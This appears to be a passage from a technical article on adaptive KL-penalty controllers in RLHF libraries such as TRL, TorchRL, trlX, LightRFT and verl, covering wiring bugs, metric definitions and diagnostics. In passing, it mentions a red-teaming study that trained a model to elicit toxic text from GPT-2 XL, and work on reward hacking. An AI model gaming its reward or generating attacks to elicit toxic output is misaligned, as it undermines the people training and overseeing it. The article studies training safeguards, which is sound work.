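A third setting, `kl_penalty`, changes what the controller measures. The default is the plain log-ratio, whose average is the true KL. The `abs` option takes the absolute value of each token's log-ratio, so positive and negative values no longer cancel. In the earlier three-token example, the KL to the reference was 0.104 nats per token, but the average absolute log-ratio is 0.42. For a 50-token response, the controller would receive 21 instead of 5.2 and would raise $\beta$ even though the policy was within its target. The `mse` option gives the $k_2$ estimate, which is close to the true KL in this example, and `full` computes the exact KL at each position from the whole vocabulary.

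### The controller's speed

TRL's controller uses the horizon formula from OpenAI's released code, with the same target and horizon as the 2019 style tasks and a starting $\beta$ of 0.2 instead of 0.15. With the default batch of 128 responses and horizon of 10,000, the largest change per batch is

$$0.2 \times \frac{128}{10{,}000} = 0.256\%.$$

Doubling $\beta$ takes about 270 batches, or 35,000 responses. The code multiplies the batch size by the number of parallel processes. With eight processes, a batch has 1,024 responses, so $\beta$ can change as fast per batch as in the 2019 style tasks.

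The controller can change $\beta$ very little in a short run. A run of 10,000 responses has 78 batches at the default size, and in that time $\beta$ can rise from 0.2 to no more than 0.244 or fall to no less than 0.164. The coefficient is in effect fixed over a run of that length, so its starting value matters much more than under the 2017 rule. Switching adaptive control off keeps the coefficient constant in the code, although Hugging Face's documentation calls this setting "linear".

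The default target of 6 nats was originally used with 24-token responses. For a 200-token response, it is only 0.03 nats per token, so keeping the default for longer responses pushes the policy to stay much closer to the reference model at each token.

The controller mishandles negative KL estimates. A true KL cannot be negative, but the average log-ratio can be if the responses don't come from the policy's own distribution, for example because the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. The trainer warns when `objective/kl` falls below −1 and suggests checking those settings. The controller treats the negative value as a KL far below its target and lowers $\beta$ at the maximum rate. Subtracting $\beta$ times a negative number also adds to the reward, so training rewards the policy for pushing the estimate further down. The `full` option avoids negative estimates, but the mismatch between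 the policy and its samples remains.

### What early stopping does

Early stopping only reduces the number of gradient steps taken on a batch. Unlike a KL penalty, it doesn't change the objective or pull the policy back. It has no coefficient to tune and carries nothing over from one batch to the next. Its drawback is that the remaining passes over the batch go unused. Like the 2017 controller, it affects how fast the policy moves but not where it ends up.

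TRL's version of early stopping acts one step late. By default, the trainer makes four passes over each batch, with one gradient step per pass. In each pass it computes the current policy's log-probabilities, takes the step, and then compares the KL with the threshold, using the log-probabilities from before the step. The KL is therefore zero at the first check. The second check measures only the effect of the first step, and if the KL is already too large, training on the batch ends after two steps. A stop at the fourth check changes nothing because no steps remain. With only one or two steps per batch, early stopping can never take effect.

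When the KL is too high, the trainer does not undo the step the optimizer has already taken, although a comment in the code describes that step as skipped. FixPO's fixup phase, in contrast, keeps taking corrective steps until the policy is back within its limit.

Even if the check came earlier, the default threshold of 1.5 nats per token would rarely matter, because it is too high to regulate ordinary updates, though it can catch a collapse. At that threshold, the geometric mean of the sampled tokens' probabilities is less than a quarter of what it was before the update. If every sampled token fell to 0.8 of its old probability, the lower end of the clipping range, `policy/policykl` would be only 0.22. In Hugging Face's reproduction of the 2019 training, early updates had a KL of about 0.0004 nats per token, nearly 4,000 times below the threshold.

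A user could set `target_kl` to 0.01, the middle target from the PPO paper, to stop training on a batch when the estimated KL exceeds 0.015 nats, the same threshold at which the 2017 rule doubles $\beta$. The $k_1$ estimate is precise enough for this with large minibatches. At a true KL of 0.015, its standard deviation is about 0.17 for a single token. If tokens are roughly independent, averaging over 128 responses of 24 tokens reduces the standard error to about 0.003. With one response per minibatch, the standard error would be about 0.035, more than twice the threshold, and noise would cause many of the stops. The trainer also logs the less noisy $k_2$ estimate as `policy/approxkl`, but does not use it for stopping.

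Another safeguard, `ratio_threshold`, multiplies the loss by zero if the probability ratio between the current and previous policies averages more than 10 over a minibatch. This doesn't limit KL, because the ratio's expected value over samples from the previous policy is 1 however far the policy has moved. An average of 10 therefore means that a few tokens have enormous ratios. The trainer still calls the optimizer after zeroing the loss, so Adam, the default, keeps moving the weights for a while using momentum from earlier gradients.

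### What the documentation called the metrics

Hugging Face's early *Trainer* documentation for TRL presented the implementation as largely following Ziegler and colleagues. It already had the target of 6 and the horizon of 10,000, but neither `target_kl` nor early stopping. Weights & Biases' early report on the library, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, also explained that the coefficient changes dynamically to reach a chosen divergence from the reference model.

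The confusion began with a later list of logged metrics. An older version of Hugging Face's *Logging* page, available as a repost, defines `objective/kl` as the mean KL "between the old and new policies". It uses the same phrase for `ppo/policy/approxkl`, which does compare the previous and current policies. Further down, the advice is to keep `objective/kl` positive so that the policy does not get too far from the reference policy.

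The trainer code and Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* both support the reading that the KL target refers to divergence from the reference model. The FAQ defines the objective KL as the difference between the current model and a reference model, and recommends keeping it between 0 and 10.

A user who believed the old definition would misread an ordinary training log:

| `objective/kl` in the log | Reading under the old definition | What it means |
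|---|---|---|
| 0 on the first batch | the first update changed nothing | training starts from the reference model |
| rises from 0 to 6 | updates are getting larger | the policy is moving away from the reference model |
| stays at 6 | every update moves the policy 6 nats | the policy stays about as far from the reference model |
| falls from 6 to 3 | updates are shrinking | the policy is moving back towards the reference model |

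The second and third rows are the most likely to cause harm. An update of 6 nats per response would be alarming, and a user who saw that figure would sensibly lower the learning rate or make fewer passes over each batch. But the actual updates may be tiny, and then these changes would only slow the run down. The user would also find no metric for the distance from the reference model, because the page defined both KLs as differences between old and new policies.

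Someone who chose settings based on the old definition could stall training. If they set `target` to 0.01, following the PPO paper, the KL to the reference soon exceeds it, and the controller raises $\beta$ by 0.256% per batch. After 1,000 such batches, $\beta$ has grown about 13-fold, to 2.6, and the policy can hardly leave the reference model. Because $\beta$ grows so slowly, the reward would stop improving without any sudden failure in the log. The opposite mistake, setting `target_kl` to 6, does no harm but makes early stopping useless, since it would trigger only at a KL of 9 nats per token.

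Even with the right definitions, the logged `policy/approxkl` can understate the KL per update, because the trainer averages it over the gradient steps and measures each value before its step. For example, if an update takes four equal steps in the same direction, the KL grows with the square of the number of steps. The four values are then 0, 1, 4 and 9 times the KL of one step, which average to 3.5 times, while the KL of the complete update is 16 times that of one step. The logged figure is thus less than a quarter of the actual KL per update.

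Hugging Face corrected the wording when it rewrote the trainer. *PPOv2 Trainer*, its page for the new version, defined `objective/kl` as the divergence between the current policy and the reference policy, as the current documentation still does. In a repost of the later logging page, Hugging Face also advises that `objective/kl` should ideally not be too large. Its earlier advice was to keep the value positive, with no caution about large values.

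### The controller disappears

The rewrite also removed the adaptive controller. Hugging Face developed the new trainer as `PPOv2Trainer` alongside the old `PPOTrainer`, then removed the old one and gave the new one its name in TRL 0.12.0. The release notes (*Major and breaking changes*) announce both changes but don't mention adaptive KL control.

The current configuration of Hugging Face's TRL uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05 on the KL to the reference and has no `target`, `horizon`, `target_kl` or `early_stopping`. The trainer logs both KLs but doesn't adjust anything in response to either, though clipping still discourages large updates. The trainer is now in the library's experimental section.

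Lowering the coefficient from the old starting value of $\beta = 0.2$ to the new default of $\beta = 0.05$ raises the optimal KL from 12.5 to 200 nats for the normally distributed rewards considered earlier. A real run with the new default would probably end well before reaching 200 nats, so the final KL depends largely on the length of training.

Hugging Face tested the new trainer on summarizing Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter model and a million episodes. A judge model preferred the summaries 64.7% of the time after PPO, up from 33.0% for the supervised model. A fixed coefficient was evidently good enough for this task. The test included no adaptive run, though, and the old controller could have made a difference over a run this long. The run was a hundred times the default horizon, enough for $\beta$ to change by many orders of magnitude if the KL stayed off target.

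The release notes give no reason for dropping the controller. Lambert describes a wider return to small fixed coefficients or, in many recipes for reasoning models, to no KL penalty. He cites open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, as an example of current practice. It uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05 and applies the penalty directly in the loss.

TRL's new trainer keeps the penalty in the reward and lets users choose between the $k_1$ (default) and $k_3$ estimators. The default is safer, since *A Comedy of Estimators* reports collapse when $k_3$ is used in the reward.

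### Two classes in TorchRL

TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, implements both controllers separately. It implements the 2017 rule in the class `KLPENPPOLoss`. The target, named `dtarg` after the paper's $d_{\text{targ}}$, defaults to 0.01, and $\beta$ starts at 1. According to the documentation, the penalty is the KL between the old and new policies, and $\beta$ adapts to match a target for that divergence. The documentation also lists the factors for halving and doubling $\beta$, but doesn't mention the paper's tolerance band around the target.

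The 2019 rule is in a separate class, `AdaptiveKLController`. Its PyTorch documentation cites Ziegler and colleagues and defines the input as the KL between "the newest policy and the initial policy". The target is again called `target`, but here it has no default, so the user must set it.

The classes also enter training at different points. `KLPENPPOLoss` is a loss function with its own $\beta$, while `AdaptiveKLController` only updates a coefficient that other code uses to compute the reward. This makes them hard to confuse in TorchRL, whereas TRL put two similarly named numbers side by side in one configuration.

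The optional `delay_actor` setting changes what "old policy" means in `KLPENPPOLoss`. When it is on, the loss measures its KL penalty from a delayed copy of the policy, such as the moving average that Hilton and colleagues proposed. A target of 0.01 then usually permits smaller updates than it would with the setting off.

According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.llm.utils*, `AdaptiveKLController` takes as input the KL's contribution to the reward, which is $-\beta$ times the KL, rather than the KL itself. It then divides by $-\beta$ to recover the KL. TorchRL's helper class for generating responses supplies the right quantity. But if a user followed the documentation and passed a positive KL, the controller would compute a negative KL and lower $\beta$ after every update, whatever the policy did.

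The helper also averages over token positions instead of summing over the response. By default, it allows up to 50 new tokens and counts the positions after the end of a shorter response as zero, so the result is the KL per response divided by 50. To match TRL's target of 6 nats, a user would have to set TorchRL's target to 0.12. Setting TorchRL's target to 6 would allow 300 nats per response.

The horizon needs converting too, because TorchRL counts stored KL values where OpenAI's code counts episodes, and the helper stores one value per batch of responses. If the user updates the controller after every batch with a horizon of 10,000, $\beta$ is effectively fixed. With batches of 128 responses, a horizon of 78 would match the speed of TRL's controller.

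## trlX, verl and other RLHF libraries: which measurement reaches the controller

The controller in an RLHF library is usually a few lines of arithmetic that compare a measured KL with the target and scale $\beta$ accordingly. The arithmetic is the same whichever two policies the KL compares, so a class that implements the rule of Ziegler and colleagues exactly can still regulate the KL per update. To find out which KL a library regulates, one has to find where the trainer calls the controller and trace its input back to the log-probabilities used to compute it.

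### trlX: a reference controller with the wrong input

trlX is an RLHF library from CarperAI. Casper, Lin and colleagues, in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), used it to train a model to write prompts that make GPT-2 XL produce toxic text. Their repository contains a modified copy of trlX from January 2023, in which the controller receives the KL per update:

1. The loss function takes the log-probabilities of the stored tokens under the current policy and the previous policy. It takes none from the reference model.
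2. It returns a statistic called `policy/approx_kl`, which the trainer keeps.
3. The trainer passes this statistic to `AdaptiveKLController`, along with the batch size. According to trlX's *RL Trainers*, the callback that contains this step runs after the model update.

Without the reference model's log-probabilities, the loss function cannot compute the KL to the reference. Yet the controller has the starting coefficient, target and horizon of the 2019 rule, and Casper and colleagues set the target to 6. They had modified the library, so CarperAI's own release may not have had the same fault.

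The measurement also lags by one gradient step, because the loss function computes it before the optimizer updates the weights.

In this version, a separate object called the orchestrator generated the responses, which may be why the trainer used a number from its own loss function. In the later version covered by trlX's *Trainers*, the trainer generates the responses itself and computes their KL to the reference, which is the right measurement.

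Casper and colleagues used batches of 4,096, so with the usual horizon of 10,000, the controller can change $\beta$ by up to 8.2% per call. It lowers $\beta$ at that rate whenever the measured KL is below 4.8, which is 80% of the target of 6. An ordinary KL per update is far below 4.8, so $\beta$ would have dropped from 0.05 to 0.005 after 27 calls. A comment beside the target contains the number 7, apparently an earlier setting. Changing the target from 7 to 6 would have made no difference, because the controller would have lowered $\beta$ at the maximum rate either way.

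Besides using the penalty, Casper and colleagues rewarded varied prompts and trained only one layer of the model in this run. Both choices would have limited the damage from a vanishing penalty.

trlX's documentation has a separate problem. trlX's *Configs* defines `target` as the "Target value for KL coefficient" and `horizon` as the number of steps the coefficient takes to reach it. Both definitions are wrong, since the target is a value of the KL, and $\beta$ has no set destination. A user who wanted $\beta$ to settle at 0.05 might set `target` to 0.05. A correctly wired controller would then try to hold the policy within 0.05 nats of the reference model and would keep raising $\beta$ once the policy had moved further. The horizon only sets the speed. While the controller processes that many responses, $\beta$ can rise by about 22% or fall by about 18%.

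### LightRFT: the right policies, averaged per token

LightRFT is OpenDILab's library for fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In *Source code for lightrft.trainer.ppo_trainer*, the trainer collects a batch of responses, takes all its gradient steps and then passes a statistic called `kl` to the controller. Where that statistic comes from depends on where the user puts the KL penalty.

If the penalty is in the loss, the trainer computes the KL between the current policy and the initial model at every gradient step. It averages this KL over the tokens of each response, then over responses, then over the gradient steps in the update, and passes the result to the controller. This average is slightly below the final KL if the policy is moving away from the initial model, but the difference hardly matters for small updates.

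If the penalty is in the reward, the controller's KL measurement comes from the code that collects the responses, before any gradient step. The only other language model available to that code is the initial model, which serves as the reference, so any KL it measures must be to the reference. The trainer then weights each response's KL value by the response's length, which is the right way to combine per-token means into an average over all tokens.

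Either way, the target has to be in nats per token. Keeping the target of 6 when moving from TRL to LightRFT lets the policy move much further from the reference model. LightRFT logs the metric as `train/kl`, among the optimization-phase metrics, so a reader might mistake it for the KL per update.

The trainer also correctly passes the number of responses as `n_steps`, as the horizon formula requires. LightRFT lets users freeze the policy at the start of a run while the value network trains. During that time the trainer correctly produces no `kl` statistic and doesn't call the controller, which would otherwise receive a KL of zero and lower $\beta$ before the policy had begun to learn.

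### verl and RL4LMs: controllers that accept any number

ByteDance's library verl also has a class for the 2019 rule. Its developers describe the input, `current_kl`, only as the current KL divergence value. The `target_kl` entry in verl's PPO guide refers the reader to the source code of that class, but the code doesn't specify which policies the KL compares or whether it is a sum or a mean.

Other entries in the guide help identify which policies the KL compares. The controller adjusts the coefficient of the reward penalty, which compares the policy with the reference model, so the KL to the reference is the natural input. The guide doesn't make clear what scale the KL is on. verl's code stops with an error if the horizon isn't positive, but a target on the wrong scale is still a valid number, so it raises no error.

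In verl, a user can also turn on the adaptive controller without affecting training. The penalty in the reward is off by default. The alternative, a penalty in the loss, has its own coefficient, `kl_loss_coef` (0.001 by default), which the loss uses even when the controller is set to adaptive.

The controller in RL4LMs, an older library for text generation, is closer to the formula in the 2019 paper. It uses the paper's gain of 0.1 and has no horizon, so $\beta$ can change by up to 2% per call whatever the batch size. A short test at the end of the file sets the target to 0.1 and passes in readings of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which move $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.098, then 0.09996, then 0.10196. The target of 0.1 suggests that the developers intended a per-token mean, since 0.1 nats for a whole response would leave the policy almost no room to change. Like TRL's controller, this one lowers $\beta$ when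 the reading is negative.

### Three wrong inputs in numbers

Suppose a reference controller with a target of 6 nats per response receives a KL per update of 0.01. The relative error is −0.998, which the rule clips to −0.2. With a gain of 0.1, $\beta$ falls by 2% after every update and is at 13% of its starting value after 100 updates.

The reading stays at 0.01 however far the policy drifts. For the normally distributed rewards from earlier, a $\beta$ of 0.29 keeps the optimal policy 6 nats from the reference model, while a $\beta$ 13% as large lets it move 341 nats away. The controller would raise $\beta$ only if a single update moved the policy more than 6 nats, and by then the training run would probably be unrecoverable.

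Suppose an update controller that follows the 2017 rule, with a target of 0.01 nats, receives the KL to the reference model. If training resumes from a checkpoint 6 nats from the reference model, the reading is 600 times the target and $\beta$ doubles after every update. The penalty holds the policy near its previous snapshot, so it cannot reduce the reading by pulling the policy back toward the reference model. After 20 updates $\beta$ is about a million times larger, and the policy is practically frozen at 6 nats.

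If $\beta$ starts at 1 and the code stores it as a 32-bit float, it overflows to infinity after 128 doublings. At the next update's first gradient step, the current policy still equals the snapshot, so the loss multiplies infinity by a KL of zero. The result is NaN, and one optimizer step with it can ruin the weights.

A run that starts at the reference model freezes much earlier. In the one-parameter example, two ordinary updates of 0.01 nats in the same direction put the policy 0.04 nats from the reference model. The controller then starts doubling $\beta$, and each doubling halves the next step. The remaining steps together move the mean no further than one ordinary update would, so the policy stops about 0.09 nats from the reference model.

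If the user sets a target of 6 nats for the whole response but the code averages over tokens, the controller receives the correct divergence, the KL to the reference, but compares it with a target on the wrong scale. With 500-token responses, the target permits 3,000 nats per response. At the intended distance of 6 nats per response, the reading is only 0.012, or 0.2% of the target, so the controller keeps lowering $\beta$ at the maximum rate.

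The reading rises as the policy drifts, so in principle the controller would eventually respond. But the mean reaches 6 nats only when the policy gives its sampled tokens about 400 times the probability the reference model gives them, as a geometric mean. The text would probably stop making sense long before that.

The reverse mistake is to set a target of 0.012 nats per token when the code sums over the response. The target then applies to the total for all 500 tokens, so the controller raises $\beta$ until the policy can barely move away from the reference model. This wastes a run, but the model stays close to its original behaviour.

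### A wrong estimator with the right policies

Using a poor estimator of the KL between the right two models is a different error from comparing the wrong models. Hu's *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods k1 k2 k3 in RLHF* (2025) defines all three standard estimators for the KL from the current policy to the reference model. Switching between them changes the noise and bias, and may change the gradient, but the same two policies are still being compared.

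The choice of estimator usually has little effect on the controller's reading. In the three-token example, using $k_2$ makes the reading 8% too low, so the policy would settle slightly too far from the reference model. Passing in the KL per update instead would make the reading about 100 times too small.

The choice matters much more in the loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that developers of methods such as GRPO may pick a formula because it estimates the KL's value well, even though a loss function affects training only through its gradient. They compare the two placements by asking how strongly each formula weights the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability. Differentiating the three estimators gives these weights for a term in the loss:

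$$k_1: \; 1, \qquad k_2: \; \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_3: \; 1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}.$$

In the three-token example, they come to:

| Estimator in the loss | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $k_2$ | 0.365 | −0.457 | −0.799 |
| $k_3$ | 0.306 | −0.579 | −1.222 |

The policy has made the first token more likely than it is under the reference model and the other two less likely. A useful penalty should lower the first probability and raise the others, which takes a positive weight on the first token and negative weights on the rest. With $k_1$, all the weights are the same, so the gradients cancel out on average because the probabilities sum to 1. The $k_2$ weights equal those of the true KL gradient at this position, even though $k_2$ is the only one of the three that is a biased estimate of the KL. The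 $k_3$ weights have the right signs, but the weight on the third token, which the policy has made much less likely, is too large in magnitude.

The match between $k_2$ and the true gradient holds only for a single position. Over a whole response, an early token also affects the KL at later positions. A penalty in the reward accounts for this effect, but a per-token term in the loss does not.

Liu and colleagues link their code to a pull request for OpenRLHF. Changing the KL estimator in the loss changes how the penalty affects the policy, but it would not fix a controller that receives the KL per update.

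When the KL penalty is in the loss, LightRFT uses one setting, `kl_estimator`, for both the loss and the controller. Choosing $k_1$ therefore gives the controller an unbiased KL estimate, but the penalty's gradient averages to zero.

Its trainer can also lose the KL penalty's gradient entirely. When the code packs several responses into one long sequence, it collects their KL values in a new tensor, and PyTorch copies the values without the information needed to differentiate them. The optimizer then treats the penalty as a constant, whichever estimator is used. Comments in the code mark parts of the packed-data handling as unsupported, so the fault may affect few users, but it would not show in the logged KL.

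### Finding the error in a log

The most useful log contains $\beta$, the number passed to the controller, both KLs and the average response length. The three wrong inputs then leave different patterns:

| Mistake | $\beta$ | KL to the reference | Number passed to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference controller receives the KL per update | falls at the maximum rate | rises past the target | stays tiny and does not follow the KL to the reference |
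| update controller receives the KL to the reference | doubles after every update | stops changing | stays far above the target |
| target per response, measurement per token | falls at the maximum rate | rises past the target | follows the KL to the reference, divided by the response length |

A falling $\beta$ is normal at the start of a run with a reference controller, because the KL begins at zero. With a target of 6, it becomes suspicious if $\beta$ is still falling by the full 2% per update after the logged KL to the reference, summed over the response, has passed 4.8. A correctly wired controller would be lowering $\beta$ more slowly by then.

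If the log doesn't include the number passed to the controller, $\beta$ alone can often reveal it. Solving the 2019 rule for the measurement gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}\left[1 + \frac{1}{K_\beta}\left(\frac{\beta_{t+1}}{\beta_t} - 1\right)\right].$$

With a target of 6 and a gain $K_\beta$ of 0.1, a rise in $\beta$ from 0.200 to 0.201 means that the controller received a measurement of 6.3. In libraries that use a horizon, $n/h$ replaces $K_\beta$. The measurement can't be recovered when $\beta$ changes by the maximum amount, because all readings below 4.8 produce the same decrease and all readings above 7.2 produce the same increase.

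Metric names are a weaker guide, but some libraries use them consistently. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, `objective/entropy` refers to the responses sampled for the current update and `policy/entropy_avg` to the optimization that follows. TRL's two KL metrics follow the same pattern, but LightRFT's `train/kl` does not, so the convention can't be assumed for other libraries.

A short test can identify which policies the KL compares, without relying on names. If a checkpoint already several nats from the reference model is run for a few batches with the learning rate set to zero, the KL per update will be zero, apart from small numerical differences, while the KL to the reference will stay at several nats. Capping the responses at half their usual length then shows whether the KL is summed or averaged over tokens, because a sum drops by roughly half and a mean changes much less.

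Neither test shows whether the penalty works. To check that, one can train from the same checkpoint with the original learning rate, no task reward and a fairly high fixed $\beta$. The KL to the reference should fall. If it doesn't, the penalty at the first gradient step on a new batch helps to locate the fault. A penalty of zero means the code is comparing the policy with its own snapshot. If the penalty is large, the code is probably comparing the right models but losing the gradient, as it does with $k_1$ in the loss.

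## EMA Policy Gradient: a reference that follows the policy

The KL to the reference measures total drift only if the reference stays where it is. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, let it move. Their reference model is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights of the model in training:

$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{ema}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

$\theta$ denotes the current policy's weights, and the averaging rate $\eta$ is the fraction of its old value that the average keeps at each update. The average starts at the original model. The loss penalizes the KL between the current policy and the averaged model with a fixed $\beta$ of 0.001, so the method has no controller. If someone added one, $\eta$ would determine what it regulates.

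With $\eta = 1$, the average never changes, so the reference is the frozen model of Ziegler and colleagues. With $\eta = 0$ and a refresh after every round, the average equals the policy's latest weights. The next round uses those weights as its snapshot, so the reference is the previous policy and the penalty applies to the KL per update. For $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the reference trails a steadily moving policy by about $1/(1-\eta)$ refreshes.

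Zhang and Ba recommend $\eta = 0.99$ with a refresh every ten rounds, which is close to keeping the reference frozen. After 500 rounds, the original weights still make up 60% of the average.

### The example with a moving reference

In the earlier example, the policy is a normal distribution with an adjustable mean $\mu$, and the reward's slope is $a$. Let the reference have mean $m$, which starts at 0. Each round maximizes $a\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(\mu - m)^2$, so the policy lands at $m + a/\beta$. The reference then covers a fraction $1-\eta$ of the gap. After $N$ rounds the policy's mean is

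$$\mu_N = \frac{a}{\beta}\,\big[1 + (N-1)(1-\eta)\big].$$

With $a/\beta = 0.4$ and $\eta = 0.9$, the first round moves the mean to 0.4, and the reference follows to 0.04. The second round moves the mean to 0.44. In every round, the mean is 0.4 from the reference before the reference updates, which is a KL of 0.08 nats. After 100 rounds, the mean is 4.36 and the KL to the original model is 9.5 nats.

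| $\eta$ | KL per update, from round 2 | KL to the moving reference | KL to the original after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 204 |
| 0.9 | 0.0008 | 0.08 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.000008 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The averaging rate changes the final distance from the original model by a factor of 10,000 without changing the KL to the moving reference.

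### What raises or lowers the steady KL

For training that takes small gradient steps instead of finding the exact maximum, Zhang and Ba derive an approximation by treating the KL as quadratic and the reward gradient as constant for a while. Each step widens the gap between the policy and the average by the learning rate $\alpha$ times the gradient, while the penalty and the averaging both narrow it. When these balance,

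$$\mathrm{KL}_* \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i\, g_i^2}{\big((1-\eta) + \alpha\beta\lambda_i\big)^2}.$$

The sum runs over directions in weight space. In direction $i$, $g_i$ is the slope of the reward and $\lambda_i$ is how sensitive the policy's output distribution is to a change in the weights. A steeper reward, a higher learning rate or an $\eta$ closer to 1 raises the steady KL, and a larger $\beta$ lowers it.

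How much each setting matters depends on which part of the denominator is larger. If the penalty's part, $\alpha\beta\lambda_i$, dominates, the term approaches $g_i^2/(2\beta^2\lambda_i)$, and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ have little influence. The example is close to this case. If $1-\eta$ dominates, the term is about $\alpha^2\lambda_i g_i^2 / \big(2(1-\eta)^2\big)$, and $\beta$ has hardly any influence.

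The second case would be awkward for a controller, which can adjust only $\beta$. Zhang and Ba mostly used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. With their $\beta$ and $\eta$, the penalty's part is larger only where $\lambda_i$ exceeds ten million. That threshold is rough because the formula assumes plain gradient ascent and a refresh at every step, whereas they used Adam and refreshed every ten rounds.

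$\beta$ can also be too large. In the same approximation, the gap starts to oscillate when $\alpha\beta\lambda$ in the most sensitive direction exceeds $\eta$, and it becomes unstable when that product reaches $1+\eta$. A controller that keeps raising $\beta$ because the KL stays high could eventually make the gap unstable.

### What a controller would report

Suppose a controller has a target of 0.08 nats for the KL to the moving reference in the example. It reads 0.08 after every round and leaves $\beta$ alone. It reads the same after 1,000 rounds, when the policy is more than 800 nats from the original model. (Code that measures the KL on freshly sampled responses, after the average has moved, would read 0.065 at $\eta = 0.9$, again in every round after the first.)

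Once the motion is steady, the policy and the reference advance at the same speed, and each step is a fraction $1-\eta$ of the gap. Therefore

$$\text{KL per update} = (1-\eta)^2 \times \text{KL to the moving reference}.$$

At $\eta = 0.9$, a target of 0.08 for the KL to the reference model amounts to a target of 0.0008 for the KL per update. The controller therefore regulates how fast the policy changes, even though its input is measured against a reference model.

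Unlike an update controller, a controller aimed at a moving reference can detect a sustained trend, though not how long the trend has lasted. The gap between the policy and the reference accumulates recent steps, so it is wider when they point the same way. If updates of 0.0008 nats went in random directions, the KL to the moving reference would average about 0.004 nats, compared with 0.08 nats if they went the same way. An update controller would measure 0.0008 nats in both cases.

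With an EMA reference, an adaptive controller cannot hold a stationary policy at the target KL. If the policy stops moving, the average catches up, the measured KL falls towards zero and the controller lowers $\beta$, however far the policy is from the original model. With a frozen reference, a stationary policy can stay exactly at the target.

The Pixelis controller had this limitation in its second phase, which used a target of 0.15 nats and $\eta = 0.99$. In the example, holding that reading for 8,000 updates would allow a drift of nearly 1,000 nats.

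### Top-k KL and the experiments

EMA Policy Gradient also changes the KL estimate, using a method between sampling a single token and summing over the whole vocabulary. Zhang and Ba's top-k estimate computes the terms for the $k$ most likely tokens exactly. It then samples one of the remaining tokens and multiplies its log-ratio by the total probability of all the remaining tokens.

In the three-token example with $k = 1$, the exact part is $0.72\log(0.72/0.5) = 0.263$. The estimate is 0.135 or 0.039, depending on which of the other two tokens the code draws. Its expected value is 0.104, which is the true value. The $k_1$ estimate from a single token ranges from −0.799 to 0.365.

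The uncorrected gradient estimate for the KL from the current policy to the reference also pushes probability away from the top tokens. Zhang and Ba cancel this push with a term that has zero value but a nonzero gradient. They also tried using the push deliberately, as a bonus for varied output.

Their baseline was GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 40,000 math problems. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 43.0% before training, 50.3% after GRPO and 52.8% after EMA Policy Gradient, with gains on all six. They credit the moving reference for this improvement.

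In the second experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to answer questions with a search engine. The scores are averages over seven question sets:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| GRPO | 31.2% |
| GRPO with moving reference | 34.8% |
| The same, with top-k KL from policy to reference | 36.4% |
| The same, with the bonus for varied output | 42.5% |
| Moving reference with top-k KL from reference to policy | 42.3% |

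The paper's headline gain of 35.6% is a relative increase, from 31.2% to 42.3%. The moving reference alone contributed 3.6 of those 11.1 points, and the new top-k KL estimate contributed the rest. With that estimate, $\eta = 0.99$ still did better than a frozen reference.

A moving reference can also perform badly when combined with other design choices. WARP, an earlier method with an averaged reference, scored only 10.6% on the search task. WARP puts the KL of the whole response in the reward, and Zhang and Ba argue that a per-token penalty in the loss is better suited to long responses with reliable rewards.

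### Replacing the reference at intervals

Periodic resets are a simpler way to move the reference. In the example, resetting it to the current policy every ten rounds gives the same average speed as $\eta = 0.9$, and the policy ends 8 nats from the original after 100 rounds instead of 9.5. But the policy jumps 0.08 nats after each reset and then stays still until the next one. A controller that measures the KL on fresh samples would measure zero just after each reset and start lowering $\beta$.

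*Scaling Up RL*, which is closely related to Nvidia's ProRL work, describes the company's use of such resets in a long training run on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The team reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first stage without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset with otherwise unchanged settings, validation scores kept rising. Every reset also restarted the optimizer, and several later ones coincided with new data, a changed reward or more responses per prompt. The results therefore support the procedure as a whole but don't isolate the effect of resetting the reference.

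Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether resets do anything that a smaller $\beta$ would not. If every stage reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $i$ stages

$$\pi_i(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,i\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

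where $\pi_0$ is the original model. This is the optimal policy of a single run with a frozen reference and a coefficient of $\beta/i$. In theory, then, replacing the reference at every iteration steadily weakens the tie to the original model, and with one round per iteration only a limit on speed remains.

In practice, the two routes led to different places. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. The figures are win rates against the human-written summaries:

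| Model | GRPO, frozen reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, they also compared the resets with a range of fixed coefficients, and no value of $\beta$ matched the resets. They attribute this to the path the policy takes during training. Late in each stage, after the reward has levelled off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flatter region, where small changes to the weights affect the reward less. The reward model scored the policy's responses more accurately there, so the next stage began with a better training signal. Reaching this region requires training well past the point where the reward stops rising.

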